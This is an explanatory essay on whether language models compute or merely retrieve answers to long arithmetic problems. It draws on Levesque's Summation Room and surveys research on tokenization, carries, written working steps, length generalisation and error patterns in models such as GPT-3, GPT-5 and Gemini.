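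Even if retrieving and computing differ only by degree, storing 10<sup>200</sup> sums is still vastly different from storing 100. As the sums get longer, Book B's table stays the same size and only the number of steps grows, while Book A needs a new table, ten billion times as big, for each number added to the list. For a model that gets sums of all lengths right, it hardly matters exactly where retrieving ends and computing begins.

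A model might add twenty-digit numbers correctly but fail at thirty digits. There are already far too many twenty-digit sums to store in a table, yet the model lacks the general ability that Levesque assumes. People also fail eventually, because they get bored, lose their place or die. Block, writing about conversation, pointed out that the claim that people could go on for ever with unlimited memory and patience is a theory about the mechanisms in their heads, which behaviour alone can't confirm. Researchers have to look at the model's errors or inside its network to find out whether it has a general method but makes mistakes in applying it, or has a method that works only for certain lengths.

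A program can also use simple tricks, which are neither tables nor general methods. Block mentioned a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If you typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it would ask what else came to mind when you thought of your father. Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, asked what it tells us when such tricks give "a good semblance" of intelligent behaviour. With sums, it is easy to estimate the size of the answer and get the last digit right, and a careless reader might not notice that the digits in between are wrong. A tester who checks every digit will find these errors.

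### Who applied this to language models?

The argument that long sums show a language model isn't a lookup table seems to have no single originator. OpenAI did a related check when it tested GPT-3 on arithmetic in 2020, searching the training text to see whether the model could have memorised the sums. People have also made the general point about size online. *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment*, by Philosophy Bear, responds to the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had called Google's language model LaMDA "a spreadsheet for words". In the comments, one reader argued that a table able to imitate a human mind would be bigger than the universe, so GPT couldn't be one. Another objected that tables can be compressed.

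*Artificial Addition*, a 2007 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a similar situation in an imagined world where people add by instinct without knowing how they do it. Their calculators contain tables of facts, typed in by experts, that cover numbers up to a hundred. If you ask one for two hundred plus two hundred, it reports an error. Philosophers there say that machines only simulate addition, and cite "John Searle's Chinese Calculator Experiment".

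To improve the machine, some experts want to type in more facts, and others want it to learn them from the Web. Still others want to copy the brain, or to train neural networks to do arithmetic without anybody understanding how. Yudkowsky thought they were all avoiding the real problem, which is that they don't understand addition. Their calculators treat "thirty-seven" as a label with no parts, whereas a real computer can add large numbers because it stores each one as an ordered row of bits.

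The essay is right that typing in more facts would never produce general addition, but it is less convincing about the other plans. Developers later trained neural networks on text from the Web, and GPT-3 learned to do short sums without being told how. If a network can also learn to add numbers too long for any table, its developers didn't need the missing insight. The network would have had to learn the structure of numbers from its training text, and researchers would have to work out afterwards what it had learned.

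### From sums back to Chinese

Levesque meant the Summation Room to refute Searle, which takes more than showing that long sums don't fit in a table, because Searle never said that his rule book was a table. Philosophy Bear describes it as one, but several readers corrected this in the comments. One of them pointed out that the man has to remember the conversation. If somebody sends in the word "blue" and then asks what they just said, a man who can take notes can easily answer, but a book of ready-made replies would need a separate entry for every word they might have sent.

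Levesque could answer that his argument doesn't depend on this. He asked for any book that would let a person produce the sums without learning to add. The obvious candidate was a table of stored answers, which can't exist. Anyone who says there is such a book for Chinese should be able to describe one that isn't a table.

Searle would probably say that Book B is such a book. The person who memorises it gets the sums right and, on Searle's view, understands nothing about numbers. Levesque comes close to agreeing, since he grants that this person may never have heard of addition. But Levesque argues that the person can still know how to add, just as Bob, who speaks French, knows how to speak Alice's first language if that language is French, even if he doesn't realise it.

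The comparison works for the skill of adding, since you can have a skill without knowing what other people call it. It works less well for understanding. Bob understands every word of French and lacks only a fact about Alice, whereas the person with Book B may not know that "4" means four. Levesque's own example therefore separates knowing how to speak a language from understanding what is said, although he says at the start of his paper that he won't need to distinguish these from each other or from being intelligent. Somebody who had learned to handle Chinese characters as the person with Book B handles digits would know how to answer questions about hamburgers without knowing that they were about hamburgers, which is the situation Searle described.

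A defender of Levesque could say that conversation requires more than addition does. Book B doesn't need to cover what numbers are for, but a book for Chinese would have to cover questions about what four hamburgers are, how they differ from three, and whether four are too many for lunch. Perhaps nobody could memorise everything needed to answer such questions and still not understand, but the Summation Room gives no evidence for this.

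Levesque moves from sums to Chinese by comparing their difficulty. In the Summation Room, the person receives a single message of 200 digits and replies with 12 digits, and even this can't be faked. Unlimited conversation in Chinese is far more complex, so he asks why anyone should think it would be easier to fake.

Addition might be a better test than conversation in one way, because a sum has only one right answer and every digit counts. A remark has many acceptable replies, and people forgive a vague one, which Weizenbaum's program relied on. Levesque would say that such tricks fail in a long conversation on any topic the questioner chooses, and he is probably right.

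Even if tables and tricks can't fake conversation, whatever produces it may not understand it. We can say that any general method of addition counts as adding, because adding just means getting from the numbers to their total. But not everyone agrees that understanding Chinese just means getting from questions to good answers, and Searle uses the Chinese Room to argue that it doesn't.

Block described a device that computes the movements of every particle in your body to predict what you would type. It needs no table of conversations, and it might run for a year as easily as for an hour, because it solves the same equations over and over. Block thought such a machine would arguably not be intelligent, since it would only be calculating the paths of particles. He admitted that he hadn't given the full argument for this, and in 2002 he told Shieber that the claim went too far.

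## What long arithmetic demands of a language model

The person with Levesque's pamphlet can look at any column he likes, start his answer from the right and take as long as he needs. A language model given the same sum receives the digits already grouped by other software, normally writes its answer from the left, and puts every token through the same number of layers. The school method is poorly suited to these conditions, but another method might work well.

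### Digits in groups of three

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, like GPT-5 after them, read digits in threes from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, showed why this is awkward with the sum 8302080 + 3529456. Adding commas changes how the digits fall into tokens:

| | Tokens without commas | Tokens with commas |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
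| Answer | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

Without commas, the first tokens of the two numbers are 830 and 352, which add up to 1,182. A carry from the next pair makes this 1,183, but the first token of the answer holds only three digits, 118. The 3 goes into the next token, in front of two digits from a different pair. With commas, every token of the answer is the sum of the two above it, apart from carries.

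Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 90 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Putting "#" signs in the same places helped about as much, so the gain probably didn't come from the models being more used to numbers with commas. Without commas, GPT-3.5 got only about 8% right when the answer was longer than both numbers. Almost all of its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, and the fourth is the digit that has to move into the next token. When the model had to copy out the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had them. This suggests that it could add numbers of this length but failed to match up the right digits.

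How digits are grouped into tokens still matters for newer models. Bie and colleagues found GPT-5 more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. Some developers avoid uneven groups by giving every digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen among the model families that do this, while newer Llama models have a token for every number of up to three digits. But in Bie and colleagues' tests, the models that read digits one at a time misaligned the two numbers more often overall.

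The grouping also determines how much a model must work out in one pass. To write 578 as one token, it must work out all three digits at once, choosing among a thousand tokens, whereas with single digits it chooses among ten at each of three steps. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) compared the two by training small versions of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, on three-digit sums with every number written units first. The five best networks that read and wrote single digits got every test sum right, while the five best that read and wrote whole numbers averaged 85%.

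Baeumel and colleagues argue that the tokens a model writes matter more than the ones it reads. The networks' learning speed supports this, but their final scores support it less well, since networks reached 99% whether they read digits and wrote whole numbers or did the reverse.

### Carries and the order of writing

To answer 4,997 + 2,006 from the left, a model has to take account of the units before it writes the thousands. Now write everything backwards:

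7994 + 6002 = 3007

The first digit of the answer, 3, depends only on the 7 and the 6. The second depends on the 9 and 0 in the tens column and the carry from 7 + 6. The third depends on the 9 and 0 in the hundreds column and another carry, but the model doesn't have to trace this carry back to the units. The 9 and 0 in the tens column gave a 0 in the answer, so that column must have added up to 10 and carried a 1. However long the numbers are, the model can work out each digit from the current column and the previous one, including the previous column's answer digit.

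Baeumel and colleagues found signs that their networks worked out some digits in advance when writing in ordinary order. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a particular digit of the answer from a network's internal activity just before it started writing. In networks that wrote single digits, units first, the probes could find the units digit but did little better than chance on the others. With ordinary order, the probes' accuracy on the second digit of the answer rose from 11% to 29% in single-digit networks and from 12% to 69% in networks that read whole numbers. Training rewards only the next digit, but a network writing in ordinary order can't reliably predict that digit without some information about the ones to its right.

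In a sum of random numbers, only one column in ten adds up to 9 and so passes on any carry it receives. The two columns to the right of a digit are therefore enough to determine whether a carry reaches it in 99 cases out of 100. A network that used only those two columns would do very well on short sums. But roughly three in ten random forty-digit sums have two adjacent columns that each add up to 9, and the network would then lack the information to determine the carry into the next column.

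### Whether one pass is enough

Whether a carry reaches a column depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits don't add up to 9. A carry arrives if those digits add up to 10 or more, but not if they add up to 8 or less or if there is no such column. A network can use this shortcut instead of moving the carry one column to the left in each layer, which would limit a hundred-layer network to adding numbers not much longer than a hundred digits.

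A column receives a carry if the nearest column to its right that doesn't add up to 9 adds up to 10 or more. In 4,997 + 2,006, the hundreds and tens both add up to 9 and the units to 13, so the thousands receive a carry. In 4,997 + 2,002, the units also add up to 9, so the thousands don't receive one. This rule can be applied to all the columns at once, and it takes no more stages for long numbers than for short ones. It seems to suit transformers, because their attention layers let the calculation at each token draw on all the earlier tokens together.

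Computer scientists study such shortcuts with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a single 0 or 1. A shallow circuit has a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and its number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Shallow circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates can add two numbers but can't multiply them. Multiplying involves adding up long columns of partial products, which also requires threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. The problems that shallow circuits with threshold gates can solve form a class called TC<sup>0</sup>.

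A single pass through a transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so under standard assumptions it can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) start from this result in *Ceiling of a Task*. But addition and multiplication are both in TC<sup>0</sup>, and so are division and adding up a long list of numbers, as *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) points out. This limit is therefore no reason to expect a transformer to fail at long sums or products in a single pass.

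Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, proved that there are transformers with a fixed number of layers and a fixed width that can add two numbers of any length. A transformer's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can also multiply two *n*-digit numbers if their width grows in proportion to *n*². Twice as many digits could therefore take four times the width, so a particular model might not be wide enough to multiply long numbers.

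The proof assumes that the network can store its internal numbers slightly more precisely as the input gets longer. Feng and colleagues think ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is precise enough in practice. With only a small fixed number of bits, a transformer of fixed depth can still add, but it can multiply long numbers only if its width grows faster than any power of *n*. This matters because people often compress models to make them cheaper to run. When Feng and colleagues reduced Llama 3.1 8B from 16 bits to 4, its accuracy fell on every arithmetic task, by nearly 20% on longer sums of three numbers.

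### Learning to multiply

A network may be able to represent a method that it does not learn in training. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers without written steps. After ordinary training on questions and answers, it got less than 1% right, and a twelve-layer network did no better. They then trained the two-layer network on examples that included the working, and removed more of the working in each round until only questions and answers remained. This network got 100% right without writing any steps.

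So two layers are enough for four-digit products, and the first network failed because ordinary training didn't find the right weights. Bai and colleagues also mention a model with two billion weights that levelled off at 95% after training on multiplication, so size may matter more than their comparison suggests.

The network that failed learned the first digit and the last two of the eight-digit answer, then the third from the right, but never the other four. Doing 47 × 36 a column at a time shows why the middle digits are hard. The units are 7 × 6 = 42, so you write 2 and carry 4. The tens are the sum of two products, 4 × 6 and 7 × 3, plus the carried 4, which makes 49, so you write 9 and carry 4. The hundreds are 4 × 3 plus the carried 4, which is 16, so the answer is 1,692.

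In general, number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, and call them *a*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub> and so on in one factor and *b*<sub>0</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub> and so on in the other. The total for column *k* is

*t*<sub>*k*</sub> = (the sum of every *a*<sub>*i*</sub> × *b*<sub>*j*</sub> with *i* + *j* = *k*) + *r*<sub>*k*−1</sub>

where *r*<sub>*k*−1</sub> is the carry from the column before. The last digit of *t*<sub>*k*</sub> goes into the answer and the rest is the next carry. When both factors have four digits, the fourth digit from the right already depends on four products and a carry that involves six more. Bai and colleagues later had the network predict these column totals as an extra task during training, and it then learned the middle digits without seeing any written working.

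*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found a similar pattern in transformers learning to multiply a long number by a single digit, which learned the answer's digits from both ends. For addition, they learned the digits from the leading one down, although carries move up from the last digit.

### What written steps add

A language model can't send a result from its top layer back to the bottom within a single pass, but once it writes the result down as a token, the next pass can build on it. To add two numbers, the model has to keep only one carry at a time, which is always 0 or 1. To multiply them, it has to keep the partial products or a running total, and with twenty-digit factors the total of one column can exceed 1,600.

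The table counts one step for each column of a sum and one for each product of two digits. It leaves out the additions in a long multiplication, though there are about as many of them as there are products. The table's last two columns assume that a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and that its errors are independent.

| Digits in each number | Steps in a sum | Digit products in a multiplication | Chance of a perfect sum | Chance of a perfect set of products |
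|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 98.0% | 67.0% |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 96.1% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 90.5% | 0.005% |

Such a model would get nine out of ten hundred-digit sums right and almost no hundred-digit products, despite using the correct method for both.

In 2021, Maxwell Nye and colleagues introduced scratchpads, in which a language model writes out its working. This helps only if each step is small enough for the model to do. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) trained six-layer transformers on ordinary text, then on arithmetic with written steps, in stages from sums to long division.

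For 983 × 43, one of these networks correctly worked out six products, such as 900 × 40 = 36,000 and 80 × 3 = 240. The format then required it to add all six in one step, and it wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269. The best network got only 11.2% of multiplications right. Kasliwal suggests adding the products two at a time, but didn't test this.

Smaller steps seem to have helped with division. When the format required a network to produce large parts of the answer at once, it got one problem out of 25 right. After Kasliwal switched to ordinary long division, one digit at a time, and changed the order of training, the score rose to 14 out of 25. In a larger test, the network solved 86.7% of divisions by a single digit but only 32.6% of all divisions. Further training, which returned to addition and subtraction, reduced the score on single-digit divisors to zero.

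The content of the working matters, at least in harder mathematics. When He et al. erased it before models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights answered mathematics problems, including some from competitions, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. They also proved that filler text can't replace the working on problems that shallow circuits can't solve. Shallow circuits can compute sums and products, so a model may not strictly need written steps for them, even if the steps make the method much easier to learn.

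### Numbers longer than those in training

A child who has learned column addition with three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit numbers without another lesson. This is length generalisation, the ability to solve longer problems after training only on shorter ones, and transformers are usually bad at it. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an ordinary transformer trained on sums of up to eight digits got only 58.6% of the answer's tokens right at nine digits, even though the test supplied the correct earlier tokens for each prediction. At 32 digits, it and the paper's new designs all scored about 15% to 17%.

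Kasliwal's networks failed even more abruptly. After the longest training, one of them correctly answered 510 of 514 sums with up to three digits and none of the 486 with four digits. It may have learned no general method, but Kasliwal points out that the tokeniser could also be the cause. It gave many two- and three-digit numbers a token of their own and split four-digit numbers irregularly, so the network also received the longer numbers in a different form. Kasliwal trained each version of the network only once, so some of the results could be due to chance.

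Some failures on longer numbers come from losing track of each digit's place. In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) labelled each digit with its position in its own number, so that the units of both numbers had the same label. They trained transformers on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, written units first. On sums of longer numbers, up to 100 digits, their best design got 99.1% completely right. It also worked at 120 digits, which is six times the training length. The previous record was two and a half times.

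The labels help explain this result. During training they started from a random number between 1 and 100, so a twenty-digit number could have labels up to 119. The networks had therefore been trained on every label needed for a hundred-digit sum, though never on so many digits at once. McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't go beyond the labels seen in training. On multiplication, their networks were nearly perfect only up to the 15 digits they had trained on.

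Two studies from 2026 got much better results with other kinds of network, which worked on a grid. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, placed the products of all pairs of binary digits (bits) on a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell repeatedly from its neighbours. After training on numbers with two to six bits, the network multiplied every test pair correctly, including 4,096-bit numbers. Transformers given the same grid learned single updates perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids.

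Wei concludes that carries have a long reach because of how people lay out the problem for a network, not because of multiplication itself. However, the network had less to learn than this might suggest, because the grid already contained the products and training included the correct result of every update.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small networks that move around a grid one square at a time, reading and writing symbols. The training data were records of a program doing arithmetic by the school method, which showed every move and symbol but not the program's internal state. One network learned to add 5,000-digit numbers from 250 records of sums with up to three digits. Another learned to multiply 1,000-digit numbers from 10,000 records of products with up to five digits. These were the longest numbers the researchers tried.

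Their tests included numbers made of one repeated digit, because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, had done well on random numbers a hundred times longer than its training examples but failed on long carries. They also extracted explicit rules from their trained networks and proved that these rules match the school method for numbers of any length.

A network can therefore learn a completely general method from short examples. But these networks had a grid to work on and were shown every step, whereas a language model learns from text people have written, which often includes only the question and the answer.

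### Calculators and code

A model that can run code avoids nearly all of these difficulties. It writes `print(4997 + 2006)`, and Python returns 7003. The model has to identify the question as addition, copy both numbers into the command and copy the result into its answer, but it never has to work out that 7 + 6 is 13. The errors that Bie and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5 Pro with code were therefore failures to use the tool or to copy its output correctly, rather than errors of addition.

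Testing a model with a calculator shows whether it can choose a method and apply it using the calculator. This is useful to know because the hard part of a question about a shopping bill may be deciding what to add and what to multiply. But a correct total is no evidence that the model could have carried out the method without the calculator, just as a correct spreadsheet total is no evidence that an accountant can add in columns.

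A model could also write a longer program that goes through the columns from the right and keeps track of the carry. It would have to state the procedure correctly for all numbers, although it might recall the program from its training text, where such programs are common. Writing the program is closer to writing Levesque's pamphlet than to following it, which is what a model does when it writes out each column and carry itself.

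Researchers can even build a calculator into the network, as *IGC* (2025) does with Llama 3.1 8B. Such a model can give the right total without calling an outside program or learning to add. Researchers therefore need to know what tools a model had before they treat a long correct answer as evidence of what it has learned. This isn't always clear with commercial models, and Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that can multiply long numbers may be relying on tools.

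## What right and wrong answers on long numbers show

A tester usually sees only a language model's answers and has to infer how the model reached them. OpenAI made such an inference about GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The researchers showed the model some solved examples, gave it 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each type, and accepted an answer only if it was exactly right.

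| Problem | GPT-3's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 100% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 80.2% |
| Adding four-digit numbers | 25.5% |
| Adding five-digit numbers | 9–10% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 29.2% |

GPT-3's developers then searched its training text for the three-digit problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, and concluded that GPT-3 was calculating the answers, sometimes incorrectly, rather than recalling them from a table.

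The search would have missed sums set out in columns or with the numbers in the opposite order. But memory alone could explain an accuracy of 80% only if the training text contained about a hundred times as many of the sums as the search found.

The drop in accuracy on longer numbers is harder to interpret. Each extra digit makes 100 times as many sums possible. If GPT-3 had only recalled sums, and had seen about as many with four digits as with three, its accuracy should have fallen from 80% to about 1%, but it fell to 25.5%. Its accuracy of 80.2% on three-digit sums corresponds to getting about 93% of digits right. If it had used one method throughout, with the same error rate per digit, it would have scored about 69% on five-digit sums instead of 10%. So GPT-3 probably worked out many of its answers, but with a method that became less reliable as the numbers got longer.

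### Common and rare numbers

If a model works out its answers, its accuracy shouldn't depend much on how often the numbers appear in its training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in the text and had the model multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50.

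Given two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the rarest tenth. It was over 20 points better at multiplying 24 than 23, although even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in the training text. For addition, it got 88.2% right and the gap between the most common and rarest tenths was 16.8 points. Razeghi and colleagues concluded that we can't interpret a model's score on these problems without looking at its training text.

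Their results suggest that GPT-J relied heavily on memory, at least for products. But the numbers people write most often, such as 2, 5, 10 and 20, are also the easiest to multiply, so even a model that computed every answer would probably show some of the gap. Ease of multiplication doesn't obviously explain why GPT-J did so much better with 24 than with 23.

The effect seems to be weaker in larger models. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on all 9,801 products of two numbers from 1 to 99. He compared their answers with how often each product appears in C4, a large public collection of web text. The correlation between a product's frequency and a right answer fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest.

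The correlation fell partly because the largest model made only 141 mistakes. With so few, it could hardly have gone above 0.2 even if every mistake had been on the rarest products. Frequency still seems to matter less in the larger models, but the change is smaller than it looks.

Sato also looked at the mistakes. The smallest model said that 1 × 1 is 2. The model with 32 billion weights gave 1,006 for 34 × 29. The correct answer is 986, so it got the last digit right and was out by 20, as a person might be after a slip in long multiplication. In the smallest model, 58% of the wrong answers were out by a multiple of ten up to 100, compared with 90% in the largest. Sato takes this as a sign that models move from memorising products to calculating them as they get bigger. The pattern is suggestive, but a model that estimated the size of the product and worked out its last digit separately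 would make the same kind of mistake.

### The easy digits of a product

The first and last digits of a product are much easier to get than the middle ones. In 47 × 36, for example, the first digit has to be 1, because any number in the forties times any number in the thirties lies between 1,200 and 1,911.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, calculated how much each part of a multiplication problem reveals about each part of the answer, and looked for matching patterns in the answers of GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They argued that the models matched parts of a problem to patterns from training instead of working through it systematically. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, similarly described what models learn as a series of shortcuts rather than an algorithm. They found that models quickly learn the first and last digits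 of long products but struggle with those in between. Bai and colleagues trained a small transformer and found that it also struggled with the middle digits.

Both a model with no general method and a person who makes occasional mistakes with the school method could get the outer digits of a long multiplication right and the middle ones wrong. The person would make most of their mistakes in the middle columns because those have the most partial products to add up. The pattern is much stronger evidence of shortcuts when a model gets the middle digits right barely more often than it would by guessing, because a careless person would do better.

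### Other bases and unfamiliar symbols

A tester can also keep the method the same and change how the numbers are written. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked models to add in bases other than ten. In base nine, a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 27 and 36, you add 7 and 6 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four, so you write 4 and carry 1. The 2, the 3 and the carried 1 make 6, so the answer is 64. A model that added in base ten instead would answer 63.

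Wu and colleagues checked separately that the models had understood the question. For example, they asked what comes after 11A in base eleven, where A stands for ten (the answer is 120). According to *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), Wu and colleagues found that accuracy fell consistently and substantially on such altered tasks even though the models understood the instructions.

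The drop in accuracy in base nine shows that the models' skill depended partly on base ten. People's skill does too, since they know by heart that 7 + 6 is 13 but would have to stop and think before writing it as 14 in base nine. So the drop shows only that a model has memorised something, possibly just the single-digit sums.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, kept base ten but replaced the digits with other symbols, such as "u" for 0 and "c" for 9, in numbers of up to 20 digits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.81% with ordinary digits to 7.51% with the new symbols, GPT-4o's from 93.39% to 9.59%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 98.92% to 16.14%. Yan and colleagues concluded that the models matched familiar patterns and hadn't learned the rule for addition.

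Yan and colleagues were right to expect more of a model that knows the rule, since the rule works equally well with other signs. But a sum in new symbols also tests whether the model can read the symbols. *Semantic Deception* (2025), which describes a similar test, divides the task into translating the symbols and then adding. For two twenty-digit numbers, a model has to translate 40 symbols before adding. If it misread 6% of them and then added perfectly, it would get only about 8% of the sums right. Yan and colleagues also included much shorter sums, where misreading would cause fewer wrong answers, so misreading can't easily explain the whole drop in accuracy.

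Models that had learned to write out long reasoning sometimes lost far less accuracy with the new symbols. Yan and colleagues had another model judge whether each answer added the columns correctly. On this measure, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 73.8% to 0.8% with the new symbols. The score of a Llama model of the same size, trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, fell from 68.9% to 42.9%. We would expect this if part of the trouble was that models had no room to translate the symbols before answering. But a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could also reason before answering fell from 89.0% to 19.8%.

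*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which had models rewrite text under invented rules, describes their rule-following as "substantial but incomplete". The models did worse as the required notation became less familiar, and numbers and punctuation seemed to be harder for them than letters. A model can have learned a rule that works well in the notation it has seen most and badly elsewhere, so it seems wrong to assume that it must have either a rule or only a set of familiar patterns.

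### How accurate newer models are

Most of the models in those studies are now years old. More recently, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models on 500 problems of each type. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits, and many had decimal points or minus signs. An answer counted as right if its first 15 significant digits were correct. The table compares models that wrote few or no steps with the same or closely related models allowed to write any number of steps up to a high limit.

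| Model | Sums, few or no steps | Sums, many steps | Products, few or no steps | Products, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 84.0% | 13.6% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |

Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators or code. They couldn't check whether the closed models used these tools anyway, so they treated the closed models' scores as upper limits.

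When GPT-5 wrote few steps, it usually got only about the first four or five digits of a product right, so it could estimate the answer but not calculate it. When it wrote many steps, averaging 8,749 tokens per product, it got nearly all of the products right. Many of these problems are far too long for a table of stored answers, so GPT-5 must have worked them out. Levesque would have allowed the person in his Summation Room any amount of paper, so the results with many steps are the fairer comparison with his test.

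Bie and colleagues tested longer sums. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers approached 100 digits, and most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Only the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code stayed close to 100%. The researchers asked the models to write only the answer, although this wouldn't necessarily stop a model such as GPT-5 from reasoning before it replied.

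The newest leading model with published results of this kind seems to be GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Sato had it multiply every pair of numbers in order of size, without writing any steps, until it made a mistake. It was right on every pair up to 126, but then gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414. This search finds errors that an average can hide. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, but its first error was on a number as small as 43.

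A model might fail on long products because it misreads the numbers. To test this, Balter and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models the same problems as numerals, words, pictures and speech. Accuracy fell steeply, often to almost zero, as the problems required more arithmetic. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of their failures came from the multiplication.

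The scores show how models did in 2025 and early 2026. Developers have since released better models, which may well score higher. The differences between the table's columns are more informative than the scores. A critic could quote 14.2% to argue that GPT-5 can't multiply, and a defender could quote 97.8% to argue that it can, and both would be reporting the test correctly.

### A good method with occasional slips

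A model whose accuracy falls as the numbers get longer may still have a sound method for adding. Suppose it gets each digit of the answer right with a probability of 0.99, independently of the others. It then gets a forty-digit answer completely right with a probability of 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or about 67%. For a 100-digit answer, the probability falls to about 37%.

Bie and colleagues found that most errors on their long sums were of two kinds. In one, the model adds as though the numbers were misaligned. For example, if it shifts the second number in 555,555 + 123,456 one place to the left, it gets 1,790,115 instead of 679,011. In the other, it carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. These two kinds accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude mostly got carries wrong, while the other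 two mostly misaligned the numbers.

A person adding carelessly on paper could make either mistake. To see whether the mistakes with carries came at random, Bie and colleagues picked sums with exactly 15 borderline columns, usually about 75 digits long. They compared where the first mistake occurred with where it would occur if the model had the same independent chance of error at each of those columns. The results matched closely for Gemma 3 and fairly well for several other models, though some were less likely to go wrong at the last borderline column.

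Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, disagree that slips are independent. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, which could write out steps, on eight repetitive tasks, including addition and multiplication, using about 200,000 prompts in total. A formula like 0.99<sup>40</sup>, which assumes independent slips, didn't fit the results well. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that a model gives slightly too much attention to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors build up over a long problem until they are big enough to change a digit.

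Their formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise level, *r*, and the other is roughly the number of ways in which a digit can go wrong. If the second number is 2, the formula for the accuracy on numbers with *c* digits becomes quite simple:

accuracy = 1 − *e*<sup>−1/(*rc*²)</sup>

Here is how this compares with independent slips, if we choose *r* so that both give 67% at 40 digits:

| Digits | Independent slips | Errors that build up |
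|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 100% |
| 20 | 82% | 99% |
| 40 | 67% | 67% |
| 80 | 45% | 24% |

If errors build up, a model can be right almost every time on twenty-digit numbers and wrong almost every time on eighty-digit ones, using the same method for both. Other researchers had described similar drops in accuracy as a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli point out that accuracy dropped even in tasks where the prompt contained the full procedure, so not knowing what to do can't explain the failures.

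Their formula fitted most of the results, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When they made the model split the numbers into digits and follow a fixed method, the formula fitted. They suspect that the model had been using different methods for different lengths. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro was calculating, but it didn't have one general method like those taught in school.

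Yan and colleagues had also found that some models did worse on sums of four to six digits than on sums of eight to ten, and took this as evidence that the models were not using a general rule. Uneven groups of digits could cause part of this pattern, as they seem to for GPT-5.

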